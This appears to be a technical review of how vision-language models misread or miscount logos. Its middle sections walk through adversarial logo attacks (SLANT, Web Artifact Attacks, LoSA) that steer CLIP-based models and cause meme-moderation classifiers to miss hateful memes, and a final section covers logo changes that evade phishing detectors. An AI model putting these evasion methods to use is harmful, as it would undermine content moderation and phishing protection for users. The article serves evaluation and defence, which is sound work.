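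To test whether the model had the necessary visual information, the researchers also trained a simple classifier on the image encoder's output from LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available VLM. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.26% of the time. The complete model was right only 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

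The encoder had therefore captured the extra leg, but the complete model did not use that information. The classifier had an advantage, however, because it had trained on thousands of examples of this exact task. The complete model also scored only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, so some of its errors come from weak counting rather than expectations about animals.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models. It used 554 hand-checked pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and one with an unusual number of parts. Most counts were small, so that errors would not simply reflect the difficulty of counting many objects. The 16 models included several from 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B.

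Choosing from four answers, the models averaged 91.6% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. The majority answer among 25 people was correct for 98.9% of ordinary pictures and 97.5% of altered ones. On altered pictures, the models gave the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong count 11.4% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6% on the altered pictures and Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.1%. An operator who chose a model by its accuracy on ordinary pictures would therefore have picked one that was worse than either of them at noticing changes.

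The models were worse at detecting removed parts than added ones. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with a part missing and 22–36% of pictures with a part added. A test that only adds stripes or points to logos could therefore overstate how well a model detects changes.

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the usual answer. Replacing a specific name in the question with a general one, such as "parrot" with "animal", made almost no difference, so the picture alone was enough to trigger it. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the subject contributes to the error. Warning the models that some pictures had been altered also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and turning on extended reasoning raised it by an average of 3.8 points for the four models tested that way.

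The evidence about logos is weaker because only 31 of the 554 pairs show them. A rate near 50% on 31 pictures has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is too wide for comparing logos with other subjects. The models scored only 66% even on ordinary currency signs, and 54% on altered ones, so much of the error on such marks may come from difficulty seeing or counting the strokes.

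The 49.5% and the earlier study's 17.05% come from different pictures and questions, so they do not show that models have improved. *SABRE* (2026) allows a somewhat closer comparison, reporting that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on counting and yes-or-no questions from the benchmark by Vo and colleagues. The five older models averaged 17.05% on counting and 25.11% on yes-or-no questions about altered pictures, so the mix of questions probably does not explain the whole gap.

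A model may improve greatly overall but still lag on logos. When Vo and colleagues tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored 30.72% across the seven domains. It scored 84.72% on chess pieces but only 14.95% on logos.

### Words with the wrong letters

Misspelt words can similarly show whether a model is reading or recognising. If a page contains "prbolem" and a model transcribes it as "problem", the model has replaced the written word with a more likely one. Traditional OCR software is a good control because it works largely character by character.

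In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues altered words in 1,706 English documents and gave the pages to seven systems, including Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the models in the textless-logo test. They scrambled the inner letters, replaced letters with similar-looking ones, or replaced every letter at random. When Qwen3-VL-235B misread a scrambled word in a scientific paper, it gave the original spelling 69% of the time. The figure was 80% for words with similar-looking letters and under 1% for random strings.

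Tesseract, a traditional OCR program, never restored a scrambled word in the same papers. Among words altered with similar-looking letters, it gave the original spelling for 15% of those it misread. Some apparent corrections can therefore come from confusing similar shapes, and only a higher rate than that of a control like this is evidence that a model knows the word. All these percentages are shares of the misread words, not of all altered words.

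Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in a larger study also called *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested 15 systems on 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean, with about 5% of the characters on each page altered. Of the scrambled English words it misread, olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents, restored 58.63% to their original spelling. The figure was 27.35% for Qwen3.5-4B, 1.65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. The problem therefore occurred even in a model specialised for documents, and its frequency varied widely among general-purpose models.

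Altered words also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unaltered words on the same page, to as much as 7.3 times its level on clean pages. The model restored up to 10% of altered words with four to six letters but none with eight or more. Many brand names are short, so a test of misspelt names should cover a range of lengths.

VLMs show a similar weakness with historical texts. In *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026), five VLMs transcribed printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers altered characters, every VLM deviated more from the displayed text than either of two traditional OCR systems did.

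These results come from documents rather than logos, so they give a reason to run the test on logos but can't replace it. A misspelt brand name in the company's usual colours and lettering gives a model more to recognise than a misspelt word in plain type, so the model may be more likely to restore the usual spelling.

A good score on misspelt text cannot replace the textless-logo test either. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely changed scrambled words back to their correct spelling, but the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reported text in 54.3% of textless logos. The comparison is only suggestive because these are different models, but copying letters accurately and recognising that a logo has no letters may be separate abilities.

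### A minimal test

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published results from the textless-logo test for any model released this year. The newer studies cover altered objects and misspelt documents, so an operator who wants to know how often a current model reports text in a symbol that has none will have to measure it.

The test needs four sets of pictures, and the first should get two separate questions:

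| Pictures | Question | Answer based on the picture | What another answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textless brand symbols | Copy any visible characters, or answer NONE | NONE | The model claims to see text that is not there |
| The same symbols, in a new conversation | Which brand does this belong to, if you know? | The brand's name | The model may not know the symbol |
| Invented textless symbols | Copy any visible characters, or answer NONE | NONE | The model reports text even without a brand to recognise |
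| Brand names with one letter changed | Copy any visible characters, or answer NONE | The altered spelling | The usual spelling suggests recognition; other errors suggest poor reading |
| Brand symbols with a part added or removed | How many stripes, points or rings are there? | The altered number | The usual number suggests recognition; other errors suggest poor counting |

The question "What does the text in this logo say?" implies that the logo contains text. Adding an explicit NONE option gives the model a simple way to report that there isn't any. Each question should start a new conversation, because a model that has just named the brand may repeat the name when asked for text.

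Two people should check every picture for text at the size the model receives. They need a rule for small marks such as the registered trademark sign, which is a character. Emblems that resemble letters should form a separate group. The golden arches look like an M, so it would be unfair to count "M" as a hallucination, but "McDonald's" would still be a false report of visible text.

Tests that use altered pictures also need the unaltered versions as controls. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) sorts answers about altered pictures into correct answers, answers that follow the usual expectation, and other errors. GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly when the pictures were unedited. After the edits, it was correct 15.1% of the time and followed the usual expectation 84.5% of the time, so the edits explain most of its failures. On fashion pictures, its accuracy was 67.8%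 even before editing, so not every error after editing can be attributed to the edits.

The invented symbols also serve as a comparison. If a model reports text for 50% of brand symbols but 5% of invented ones of similar shape and complexity, recognition probably accounts for most of the difference. If it reports text for 50% of both, the question or the model's general tendency to report text is a more likely cause. An operator who includes distortions should apply them to the textless symbols and report those results separately from the results for lettering.

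The number of pictures depends on how precise the answer must be. For an expected rate p and a 95% margin of m, the required number is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

When the true rate is unknown, it is safe to assume 50%, because that rate needs the largest sample. A margin of error of 10 percentage points then requires 97 symbols, and a margin of 5 points requires 385. About 100 pictures in each set are enough to detect a problem as common as the one Li and colleagues found. Each picture should show a different brand, because testing ten photographs of one logo reveals little about other logos.

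A model that reports no false text in a test of 100 symbols could still have a true false-text rate of up to about 3%. With 300 symbols and no errors, the upper limit falls to about 1%. A system that processes a million product photographs a month could produce thousands of errors at either rate.

Comparing two versions of a model takes fewer logos if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose the old version reports false text for 110 of 200 logos and the new one for 92. If each version had been tested on a separate sample of 200, the 9-point difference would be smaller than its margin of error, 9.8 points. But suppose both were tested on the same 200, and the error disappeared for 30 logos and newly appeared for 12. The other 158 gave the same result both times, so they don't help show which version is better. The difference between 30 and 12, divided by the square root of their sum, is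 2.8. Values above 1.96 are unlikely to arise by chance, so the improvement is probably real.

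## Symbols that change a model's answer

A model that wrongly reports the text "McDonald's" in the bare golden arches may still classify the rest of the picture correctly. Three published methods test whether a symbol can change that classification too. SLANT and Web Artifact Attacks search thousands of existing logos for those with the strongest effect, while LoSA keeps a logo's outline and changes its colours. All three were published as attacks, but an operator can also use them to find a model's weak points before an attacker does.

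### Searching a bank of logos

Ordinary test sets contain few logos, and these are usually unlabelled. For SLANT, Qraitem and colleagues therefore pasted logos onto test pictures from their bank of about 87,000, which they had filtered from a web dataset.

The search needs a target class, a set of pictures and a model to query. It pastes one logo into the top-left corner of every picture and records how often the model answers with the target:

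score(a) = pictures classified as the target with logo a / all pictures

After repeating this for every logo, it keeps the 50 with the highest scores. Suppose the target is "traffic light" and the test set has 500 street photographs without traffic lights. If the model answers "traffic light" for 10 of them with one logo and 150 with another, the logos score 2% and 30%.

A high score doesn't prove that the link is spurious, because a logo that depicts a traffic light would also score well. One of the researchers removed such logos from the top 50 by hand, which took less than two minutes per task.

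The search needs only the model's answers, not its weights, but trying 87,000 logos on 500 pictures takes 43.5 million classifications. That is feasible on a private copy of a model but much harder through a service that charges for or limits queries.

### Memes, objects and faces

The most serious result is in moderation, where Qraitem and colleagues tested three classifiers that decide whether a meme is hateful. All three use CLIP with its weights fixed and add a smaller trained component on top. The researchers set each classifier's threshold on one set of memes, then pasted up to four logos into the corners of memes from a separate test set.

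As the number of logos grew, the accuracy of two classifiers fell towards 50%, and the share of hateful memes they caught fell almost to zero. The share caught matters more for a platform. A classifier that calls every meme harmless catches no hateful ones, but its accuracy can look tolerable because it is right about all the harmless ones.

The object test used CLIP on ImageNet with four target classes: traffic light, iPod, starfish and parachute. Adding logos lowered CLIP's overall accuracy, and lowered its precision on the target class even more, in some cases almost to zero. Precision is the share of pictures labelled "traffic light" that really show one, and fairly few errors can lower it sharply. For example, if 10 of 10,000 pictures show traffic lights and the model labels all 10,000 correctly, its precision is 100%. If a logo then makes it label 1% of the other pictures "traffic light",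 it adds about 100 errors and precision drops to 9%.

The researchers also tested judgements about people. They asked GPT-4 for pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "greedy" and "generous", and had CLIP choose between them to describe photographs from two collections of faces. With four logos, two versions of CLIP chose the negative adjective almost every time. The effect varied between adjectives. In one set of results, a single logo raised the rate of "greedy" by about 40 percentage points and the rate of "cruel" by almost 60.

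Those rates are little guide to how strong the links are. A face is no evidence of greed or generosity, so the picture gave little support to either word, and even a weak link could decide the answer. Overturning an answer that the picture clearly supports would take a stronger one. Still, any system that rates people's character from photographs would have this weakness, though attempting the task at all is the more basic problem.

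Qraitem and colleagues tested LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its image encoder, with logos that had worked on CLIP. They asked LLaVA questions such as whether a person was "(1) Greedy or (2) Generous" and looked for the number in its reply. It gave the negative answer more often as they added logos, so the language model did not fully correct for the logos' effect on the encoder.

The negative adjective comes first in that example. If it came first in every question, and LLaVA tends to pick the first option when the evidence is weak, a logo could also have raised the negative rate just by making the picture harder to interpret. Swapping the adjectives in half of the questions would separate the two explanations.

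### What random logos show

A logo in the corner covers part of the picture and adds clutter, and either could cause errors without any learned association. To test this, the team repeated the three tasks with logos chosen at random from the same bank. Overall, the random logos changed the results little, so covering the corners or adding clutter is unlikely to explain the large effects.

If an operator pastes a few well-known logos onto some pictures and the model's answers don't change, that is little evidence that the system is safe, because most logos have no effect. Finding the small number that do requires a search.

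The list of dangerous logos will also go out of date. Qraitem and colleagues point out that logo use on the web changes with marketing campaigns and public opinion, so a model trained on newer data may associate logos with different things. An operator who replaces a model has to repeat the search.

### Separating emblems from lettering

Many of the logos in SLANT's bank contain words, so a successful logo's effect could come from its lettering, its emblem or both. For Web Artifact Attacks, Qraitem and colleagues used OCR to sort their material into three types and removed any text that spelled out one of the classes, since that would be a typographic attack.

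| Type of artifact | Examples that the search found |
|---|---|
| Text that doesn't match the class name | "senors" for "senior"; "K-POP" for "South Korea" |
| Graphics with text | A "Japan Cloud" logo for "Japan" |
| Graphics without text | Red-and-white designs for "Japan"; brown logos for "brown hair" |

Some of the "non-matching" text that the search found matches the class in meaning though not in spelling, such as "KID" for "child" and "Youth" for "teen". Similarly, the successful textless graphics for "Airbus" included the Airbus logo itself. A model that responds to it has recognised the brand correctly but given it too much weight. Basketball logos that pushed pictures towards "Boeing" are better examples of a spurious link. The researchers suggest that their round and wing-like shapes may be responsible.

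The search for a target class starts with as few as 10 pictures from each of the other classes. It pastes each artifact onto them at random positions and ranks the artifacts by how often the model answers with the target class. Only the highest-ranked artifacts go on to a second round, which tests them at a set of fixed locations. Testing every combination of 87,000 artifacts, 20 pictures and nine locations would take 15.7 million classifications, while the first round alone takes 1.7 million.

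The team measured the final success rates on new pictures, which is essential after such a large search. Suppose 10,000 logos each have a true success rate of 20%, and an operator tests each one on 20 pictures. By luck alone, about 26 logos will succeed on at least half of their pictures. They will top the ranking, but their success rate on new pictures will be about 20%.

### Checking that the logo did not just hide something

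A logo pasted over someone's mouth can change "smiling" to "frowning" simply by hiding the smile. Qraitem and colleagues guard against this with a masking check. For every test picture, they make a second version with a plain mask where the artifact would go. If the model no longer classifies that version correctly, they discard the picture. They define the attack success rate (ASR) as

ASR = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(xᵢᵃ) = c\* and f(xᵢ^¬l) = c ]

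Here f is the model, xᵢᵃ is picture i with artifact a, and xᵢ^¬l is the same picture with location l masked. The correct class is c and the target is c\*. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of pictures that passed the masking check.

In a hypothetical test with 200 photographs of smiling people, the target answer is "frowning". With the mask in place, the model still answers "smiling" for 160 of them, so only those 160 count. The logo changes the answer to "frowning" for 88 of the 160, a success rate of 55%.

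If the logo also produced "frowning" for 36 of the 40 discarded pictures, a tester who skipped the masking check would overstate the success rate as 62% (124 of 200). Dividing the 88 valid successes by all 200 pictures would give 44%, which is too low because it counts the discarded pictures as failed attacks.

A drawback of the check is that it removes pictures the model only just gets right, where an attacker can change the answer most easily. It also doesn't show whether a different logo in the same place would have worked as well, so an audit should include SLANT's random logos alongside the mask.

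Success rates also depend on how many answers the model can choose from. If "smiling" and "frowning" are the only options, every error on a smiling face counts as a success. With 30 options, most random errors would land on something other than the target. The paper found that tasks about people were more vulnerable than identifying countries or aircraft. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that this is because text often appears near people in web data, and aircraft recognition depends on finer visual details. But the tasks about people offered only two to four answers, which could also have raised their success rates. A fair comparison would give every task the same number of options.

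### What worked, and how well

A single type of artifact succeeded in up to 90% of cases. Text was the most effective type, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without text. Combining text with either kind of graphic raised the success rate to nearly 100% in some tests. These are the highest rates found, and an average logo succeeds far less often.

In slides presented at the ICCV conference, Qraitem and colleagues report that their non-matching text worked better than earlier typographic attacks, which use the class name. The comparison is uneven, because their search picks the best of thousands of strings while a typographic attacker has only one word to try. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of attempts, for instance by letting the typographic attacker vary the font and colour of the class name.

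In the main tests, each artifact was a tenth of the picture's size, which means about 1% of the area if "size" refers to width and height, or 10% if it refers to area. Making the artifacts smaller or more transparent weakened them, and this affected textless graphics the most. Artifacts succeeded most often near the top centre of the picture, although position affected textless graphics less than it affected text.

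Textless graphics are the weakest type of attack but also the hardest to catch. OCR has no characters to extract, and the tested prompting defence helped least against them. Ranking threats by success rate alone would put these symbols last, even though they may be the most likely to get past a filter.

The ranking may not hold for other tasks either. In *Supplementary for Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) also tested retrieval, in which the model picks the caption that best fits a picture. Graphics with text succeeded in 83.4% of cases, while graphics without text did about as well as text alone (63.8% and 63.4%). The supplement does not specify whether success meant making the model choose any wrong caption or a particular one, which is harder.

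Qraitem and colleagues found that models trained on DataComp, a web dataset filtered more carefully than LAION, were only slightly more robust than models trained on LAION. They explain that DataComp's filter selects for image quality and similarity to standard test sets, so there is no particular reason it would remove logos. A filter designed to remove them might do better.

Larger image encoders were more vulnerable to text in images, possibly because they read it better. An upgrade that improves a model's reading can therefore make these attacks more effective, so the operator should repeat the attack tests after installing it.

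### Carrying an attack to another model

Searching on a substitute model helps an attacker only if the artifacts it finds also work on the target. Qraitem and colleagues found that artifacts kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on another model. For example, an artifact that succeeded on 80% of pictures with the first model and 72% with the second would keep 90% of its effectiveness.

The artifacts lost the most effectiveness on SigLIP, which learns to judge each image-caption pair separately instead of comparing the captions in a batch as CLIP does. Many still worked on SigLIP, so the cause is not specific to CLIP's training method. But the models compared learned from similar web data, which may be why they share so many associations.

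Transfer can also help defenders. Running the 43.5 million classifications from the earlier example on a large generative VLM would take a lot of compute, but an operator can run the search on the system's image encoder and test only the few hundred most effective logos on the full system. This will miss any associations that arise in the projector or the language model. The operator also needs to know which encoder the system uses, which a supplier may not disclose.

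### Changing a logo's colours

Searching a bank of logos limits the attacker to symbols that already exist. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts a chosen logo. Its method, LoSA, keeps the logo's outline and proportions but uses a program to choose the colours inside it, its position and its size.

LoSA attacks two models at once. One classifies an ordinary colour picture, and the other classifies an infrared picture of the same scene, as a surveillance system might do to work at night. The attack succeeds only if both models give the target class as their top answer. LoSA chooses one design, and a small neural network estimates how its visible colours would look in infrared.

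For each model, the program measures how far the target's score exceeds its strongest rival's, relative to the spread of all the scores. It then searches for a design that gives the target a lead in both models. The model with the smaller lead counts most, and the program penalises a large gap between the two leads.

Suppose one design puts the target 2.0 ahead in the visible picture but 0.5 behind in the infrared one, while another puts it 0.6 ahead in the visible picture and 0.4 ahead in the infrared one. The first has the higher total, but only the second succeeds, because the target leads in both pictures. LoSA ranks the second design higher.

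The method needs the complete list of class scores from both models, but not their weights. It starts with 20 designs, evaluates them and moves each towards the best found so far, for up to 200 rounds. A single scene can therefore require 4,000 designs and 8,000 model queries. Hiding the scores would block the method in this form, and thousands of nearly identical uploads should be easy for an operator to notice.

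Zhang and colleagues tested LoSA on OpenAI's CLIP with pictures from four datasets, comparing it with random patches and three earlier methods for attacking visible and infrared systems. The table gives the share of picture pairs for which both models answered with the target:

| Dataset | LoSA | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| RGBDT500 (tracking videos) | 44.67% | 2.67% |
| LasHeR (tracking videos) | 71.00% | 9.00% |
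| COCO (everyday scenes) | 29.09% | 3.03% |
| CrowdHuman (crowds) | 90.00% | 10.00% |

The gap is partly due to the choice of task. The earlier methods were built to hide objects from detectors, and Zhang and colleagues adapted them to a different problem, making two classifiers agree on "horse". When any wrong answer from both models counted as a success, the best earlier method reached 35.33% on LasHeR, compared with LoSA's 76.33%.

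The differences between datasets are harder to explain. The researchers included a pair from LasHeR or CrowdHuman only if both models answered "person" before the attack. They had no such requirement for COCO. LasHeR and CrowdHuman have the highest rates, perhaps partly because "person" is a broad label that is easy to displace, but the paper does not test this.

Some of the rates are also reported to two decimal places but are less precise than that. The 300 RGBDT500 pairs came from only nine videos, and frames from one video look much alike, so the pairs amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests. The COCO percentages imply a sample of 165 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points.

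### From labels to captions and answers

Zhang and colleagues then gave the altered pictures to six generative VLMs without adjusting the logos again. They counted how often the output described the target as part of the scene. A caption that mentions a horse standing in the street would count, but a mention of a horse printed on a shirt would not, because it is correct.

On average, the target appeared in 29.86% of captions for visible pictures and 41.11% for infrared ones. When the models had to name objects, the rates were 23.36% and 47.26%. SLANT had already shown that an effect on CLIP can carry over to LLaVA's forced choices, and these results extend that finding to free descriptions.

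This test of transfer is less demanding than it appears. Four of the six VLMs use the CLIP image encoder that LoSA had attacked, so they received image features that the attack had already changed. The other two use a version of EVA-CLIP, a related model.

The logos did much less damage to answers on general questions, where accuracy fell by 1.8 to 7.1 percentage points, depending on the model. An operator who monitors only overall accuracy could easily miss an attack that changes the answer to an important question, such as what object a person is carrying.

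Another language model graded caption quality on a scale of 0 to 100. For LLaVA-1.5, the optimised logo lowered the score on visible pictures by 14.19 points, and a random patch lowered it by 2.14. For one version of BLIP-2, the logo lowered the score by 4.99 points and the random patch by 4.56, so most of the BLIP-2 loss seems to come from having any patch in the picture. How often the target appears is therefore better evidence of a targeted attack than the fall in caption quality.

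### Meaning, co-occurrence or optimisation

A symbol could change a model's answer because it means something, because it often appeared beside the target in the training data, or because a program adjusted it until the model gave the wrong answer. A defender needs to know which of these applies, since removing an association learned from the training data would not stop an attacker who can change the answer with arbitrary colours.

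SLANT and Web Artifact Attacks used existing logos without redesigning them, and these were enough to change answers, at least on the models tested. LoSA doesn't show this, because Zhang and colleagues report no results for the same logos in their original colours. Random patches almost never produced the target, but this doesn't establish whether the unaltered logos would have done so.

The missing comparison matters because the logos in the published examples push the models towards the animals they depict: "elephant" for Evernote, "bear" for Golden Bear and "horse" for Ferrari. Five pairings of logo and target were fixed in advance. CLIP might answer "horse" for some pictures with an ordinary Ferrari badge, so the published rates combine the effect of tuning with any existing link. The rates also don't show that an attacker could use a horse-shaped logo to make a model answer "umbrella".

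On a mixed sample, the full LoSA method succeeded in 71.17% of cases, compared with 50.39% when the researchers removed everything that creates a pattern inside the logo. By the paper's formulas, that should leave the outline filled with one flat colour. Success fell to 49.09% when the program could not adjust the logo's position and size. Much of the attack's strength therefore seems to come from a recognisable shape in a well-chosen place, and the colour pattern adds about 20 percentage points.

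Co-occurrence is the hardest explanation to confirm. Qraitem and colleagues plausibly attribute the links they found to branding in web data, but they did not count how often each successful logo appeared with the target's name in captions. Some of their examples have simpler explanations. The Apple logo pushes CLIP towards "iPod" because Apple makes iPods, and brown logos may push it towards "brown hair" through their colour alone.

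The meme results are especially hard to interpret. The researchers saw no clear connection between the successful logos and harmlessness. The link might be purely statistical, but the logos could also exploit a quirk of the component added on top of CLIP, where the classifiers learned to tell hateful memes from harmless ones. That could happen even if CLIP had never encountered the logos beside a word like "harmless". Testing the same logos on plain CLIP, with "harmful" and "harmless" as labels, would help show whether the link is in CLIP or in the added component.

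An operator who finds a symbol that changes an answer can narrow down the cause by pasting different things in the same place at the same size:

| What to paste | What a change to the target suggests |
|---|---|
| A blank patch | The symbol hides something important |
| Random logos | Almost any logo in that place causes the error |
| The symbol cut up and rearranged | Its colours or texture are enough |
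| The symbol's outline in one flat colour | Its shape is enough |
| The unaltered symbol | The model responds to the complete design |
| The symbol after optimisation | Tuning adds to the effect |

Suppose a model gives the target answer for 4% of pictures with random logos, 40% with the unaltered symbol and 85% with an optimised version of it. The symbol itself then accounts for about 36 percentage points and the optimisation for another 45. Even if a defence completely removed the learned link between the symbol and the answer, the model might still be vulnerable to the optimised version.

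To test co-occurrence directly, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether the training data pairs the logo with the target. Lin and colleagues made this kind of comparison for captions that repeat the text in a picture. Doing the same for logos would be expensive but would settle the question for the symbols tested.

### Printed logos

All three methods added logos to image files, and none was tested on photographs of printed logos. This is realistic for an upload form, where the attacker controls the file, but the results are much weaker evidence about logos on clothing or stickers, despite the word "wearable" in the LoSA paper's title. Zhang and colleagues leave physical tests to future work.

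LoSA faces two obstacles on real clothing. First, it optimises a new design for each scene, but a person walking past a camera wears the same shirt in every frame. A useful test would measure one fixed design on many new pictures. Second, thermal cameras record heat, so two colours of ink at the same temperature can look almost identical in infrared. When the researchers replaced the infrared pattern with uniform grey, success on the mixed sample fell from 71.17% to 42.34%. A real print might do worse still if its outline also disappeared.

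### Newer generative models

The models in these studies are old as of October 2026. OpenAI's CLIP dates from 2021, and the most recent generative VLM in the LoSA tests, LLaVA-1.6, dates from 2024. The results remain relevant to the many systems that still use encoders from the CLIP family, but they do not show how often the attacks would succeed against a current commercial model.

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares giving a model a misleading answer in the text prompt, in speech, and as text in the picture. Text in the picture worked best against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, succeeding in 49.82% of cases, and against Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 56.72%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the text prompt worked best, at 46.56%.

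Those rates show that newer models can still follow words placed in a picture, but the rates don't apply to symbols. In Web Artifact Attacks, text was considerably stronger than textless graphics on most tasks, and a newer model might follow words but ignore emblems, or the reverse. Li and colleagues measured logo hallucinations in 2025 and showed that generative models from that year link textless symbols to names, but they did not test whether the symbols changed a model's decision about anything else in the picture.

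An operator can test whether logos found by searching an openly available encoder also change the decision of the operator's own system. The test should use the system's real question and include random logos and blank patches for comparison. If the searched logos change the decision no more often than the random ones, the links found on the encoder have probably not carried over to that system for that question, though a search on a different encoder might find others that do.

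## Logos in phishing detection

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank, shop or other organisation so that visitors will type in their passwords. Copying the organisation's logo makes the page more convincing, but it also lets a detector compare the logo with the page's address. If the logo belongs to a bank but the address doesn't, the page is probably fake. Phishing detection therefore relies on the same association between logo and name that causes errors in text extraction.

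### From logo to verdict

Suppose the invented Harbour Bank has its website at harbourbank.example. A customer receives a message linking to a page at account-check.example, which shows the bank's emblem, a blue anchor without lettering, above boxes for a username and password. A brand-based detector would handle the page in four steps:

1. Capture a screenshot, the page's HTML code and its address.
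2. Infer which brand the page claims to represent. The blue anchor points to Harbour Bank.
3. Look up the domains that belong to this brand. The only one on record is harbourbank.example.
4. Compare them with the page's own domain. They differ, so the detector flags the page as phishing.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPhish*, write this rule as

f(w) = phishing, if g(w) = b and domain(w) ∉ domains(b)

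f(w) = benign, otherwise

Here w is the page, g(w) is the brand the detector infers from it, and domains(b) is the list of brand b's domains. The "otherwise" case includes every page on which the detector finds no brand.

The only text on the fake page is "Username" and "Password", which doesn't identify a bank, so the model should recognise the bank from its textless anchor logo. Reporting that the bank's name is visible would still be a logo hallucination. The detector should use the VLM to identify the brand the page appears to belong to, and take any text from the HTML or OCR software. If the VLM also supplied the text, it could recognise the anchor and wrongly report "Harbour Bank" as visible text, which would then appear to confirm its identification of the brand.

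### Two opposite errors

If the attacker changes the logo so much that the detector finds no brand, the fake page passes. The detector can also block legitimate pages by mistake. For example, a charity might display Harbour Bank's logo to thank the bank for a donation. If the detector mistook the charity's page for the bank's, it would find that the domain didn't match the bank's and block the page.

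An attacker rarely benefits when the detector mistakes one brand for another. If the detector takes the anchor for a shipping company's logo, it still flags the fake page, because the page's domain is not on the shipping company's list either. A test of missed phishing should therefore count the fake pages that pass, not every wrong brand name.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured both errors. The researchers edited the logos in screenshots of 110 brands' websites and paired the screenshots with either the real address or a lookalike. Two of the detectors they tested, neither of them a VLM, were Phishpedia, which finds logos in a screenshot and compares them with stored reference logos, and PhishIntention, which also looks for a login form and uses OCR to read lettering in logos.

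When the researchers swapped in a different logo but kept the real address, Phishpedia wrongly flagged 44.1% of the pages, up from 7.3% with the original logos, and PhishIntention wrongly flagged 17.6%, up from 2.7%. On lookalike addresses, Phishpedia flagged 45.9% of the pages with swapped logos, but it named the imitated brand in only 3.8% of those cases. Flagging them was still correct because the domain matched neither brand.

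### Altered logos

Some of the other changes made both detectors miss far more fake pages. The table gives the share of pages on lookalike addresses that each detector flagged:

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Rotated | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Changed between capital and small letters | 35.6% | 11.1% |
| New font | 34.7% | 13.2% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
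| New colours | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |

Phishpedia lost almost three quarters of its detections when the colour scheme changed, while PhishIntention lost about half. OCR may explain some of this difference, because lettering stays readable in another colour. But both detectors lost about half of their detections when the letter case changed, so any benefit from OCR is inconsistent. PhishIntention also caught fewer pages than Phishpedia in every row, partly because it ignores pages on which it finds no request for login details.

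Phishpedia matches two logos only if their similarity is at least 0.83. It scored one altered Facebook logo from a real phishing page at 0.78, so it did not flag the page. PhishIntention scored the same logo at 0.92 using OCR. A lower threshold would have caught this page, but it would also match more legitimate logos to the wrong brand.

Subtle pixel changes, calculated to mislead a model, reduced detection less than new colours did. Phishpedia still flagged 58.8% of the pages with these changes. An operator with little time should therefore test recoloured and blurred logos before more elaborate attacks.

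Ji and colleagues checked 500 images themselves to make sure the changes were not too obvious, but they did not test whether the altered pages would still deceive visitors. A phishing page without a logo may get past the detector but persuade fewer people to enter a password.

### What real phishing pages contain

The same study ran the detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023, then examined 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. Among Phishpedia's misses, 26.4% showed logos that looked very similar to the real ones, 19.4% showed an outdated logo, 15.7% had a changed logo background, 8.8% had no logo and 5.8% had a recoloured one. Recolouring was much less common in practice than its effect in the laboratory might suggest.

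These counts do not show what the attackers intended. An outdated logo may be a deliberate trick, or it may come from an old copy of the brand's website. Either way, the remedy is to add logos to the detector's reference list. Adding about 100 logo images to Phishpedia's list of 3,064 raised its detection rate from 74.5% to 88.0% for brands on the list. When the researchers included brands not on the list, the rate fell to 70.5%.

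More recent evidence suggests that many phishing pages are easier to identify by their text than by their logos. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 64 phishing kits, ready-made packages that criminals use to set up fake sites. The kits imitated Amazon, PayPal, Facebook or Wells Fargo. A logo recognition service found the brand's logo in 42.2% of them, while OCR found its name in 90.6%. For pages written by language models, the figures were 18.2% and 84.4%.

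The logo figure is based on only 64 kits, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. It may also be too low, because the recognition service could have missed some logos. But the gap between logos and names is too large to be due to chance, and a detector that ignores text misses a lot of evidence.

### Combining text with the logo

In 2024, *KnowPhish* introduced a database of about 20,000 brands with their names, logos and domains, drawn mainly from the public database Wikidata. Replacing Phishpedia's original list of 277 brands with this database raised Phishpedia's detection rate from 40.2% to 72.8% on 5,000 phishing pages collected in 2023.

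The researchers then added text analysis to the procedure. A language model summarises the page from its HTML and address, and a smaller model classifies whether the page asks for login details. If the page does, the detector looks for a known logo in the screenshot. If it finds none, it searches the database for the brand named in the summary.

This combined detector caught 86.9% of the phishing pages. It caught 70.0% without the text step and 71.7% without the logo step, so each step found pages that the other missed. The detector also wrongly flagged 96 of 5,000 legitimate pages, or 1.9%. At that rate, a service that checks a million legitimate pages a day would produce about 19,000 false alarms.

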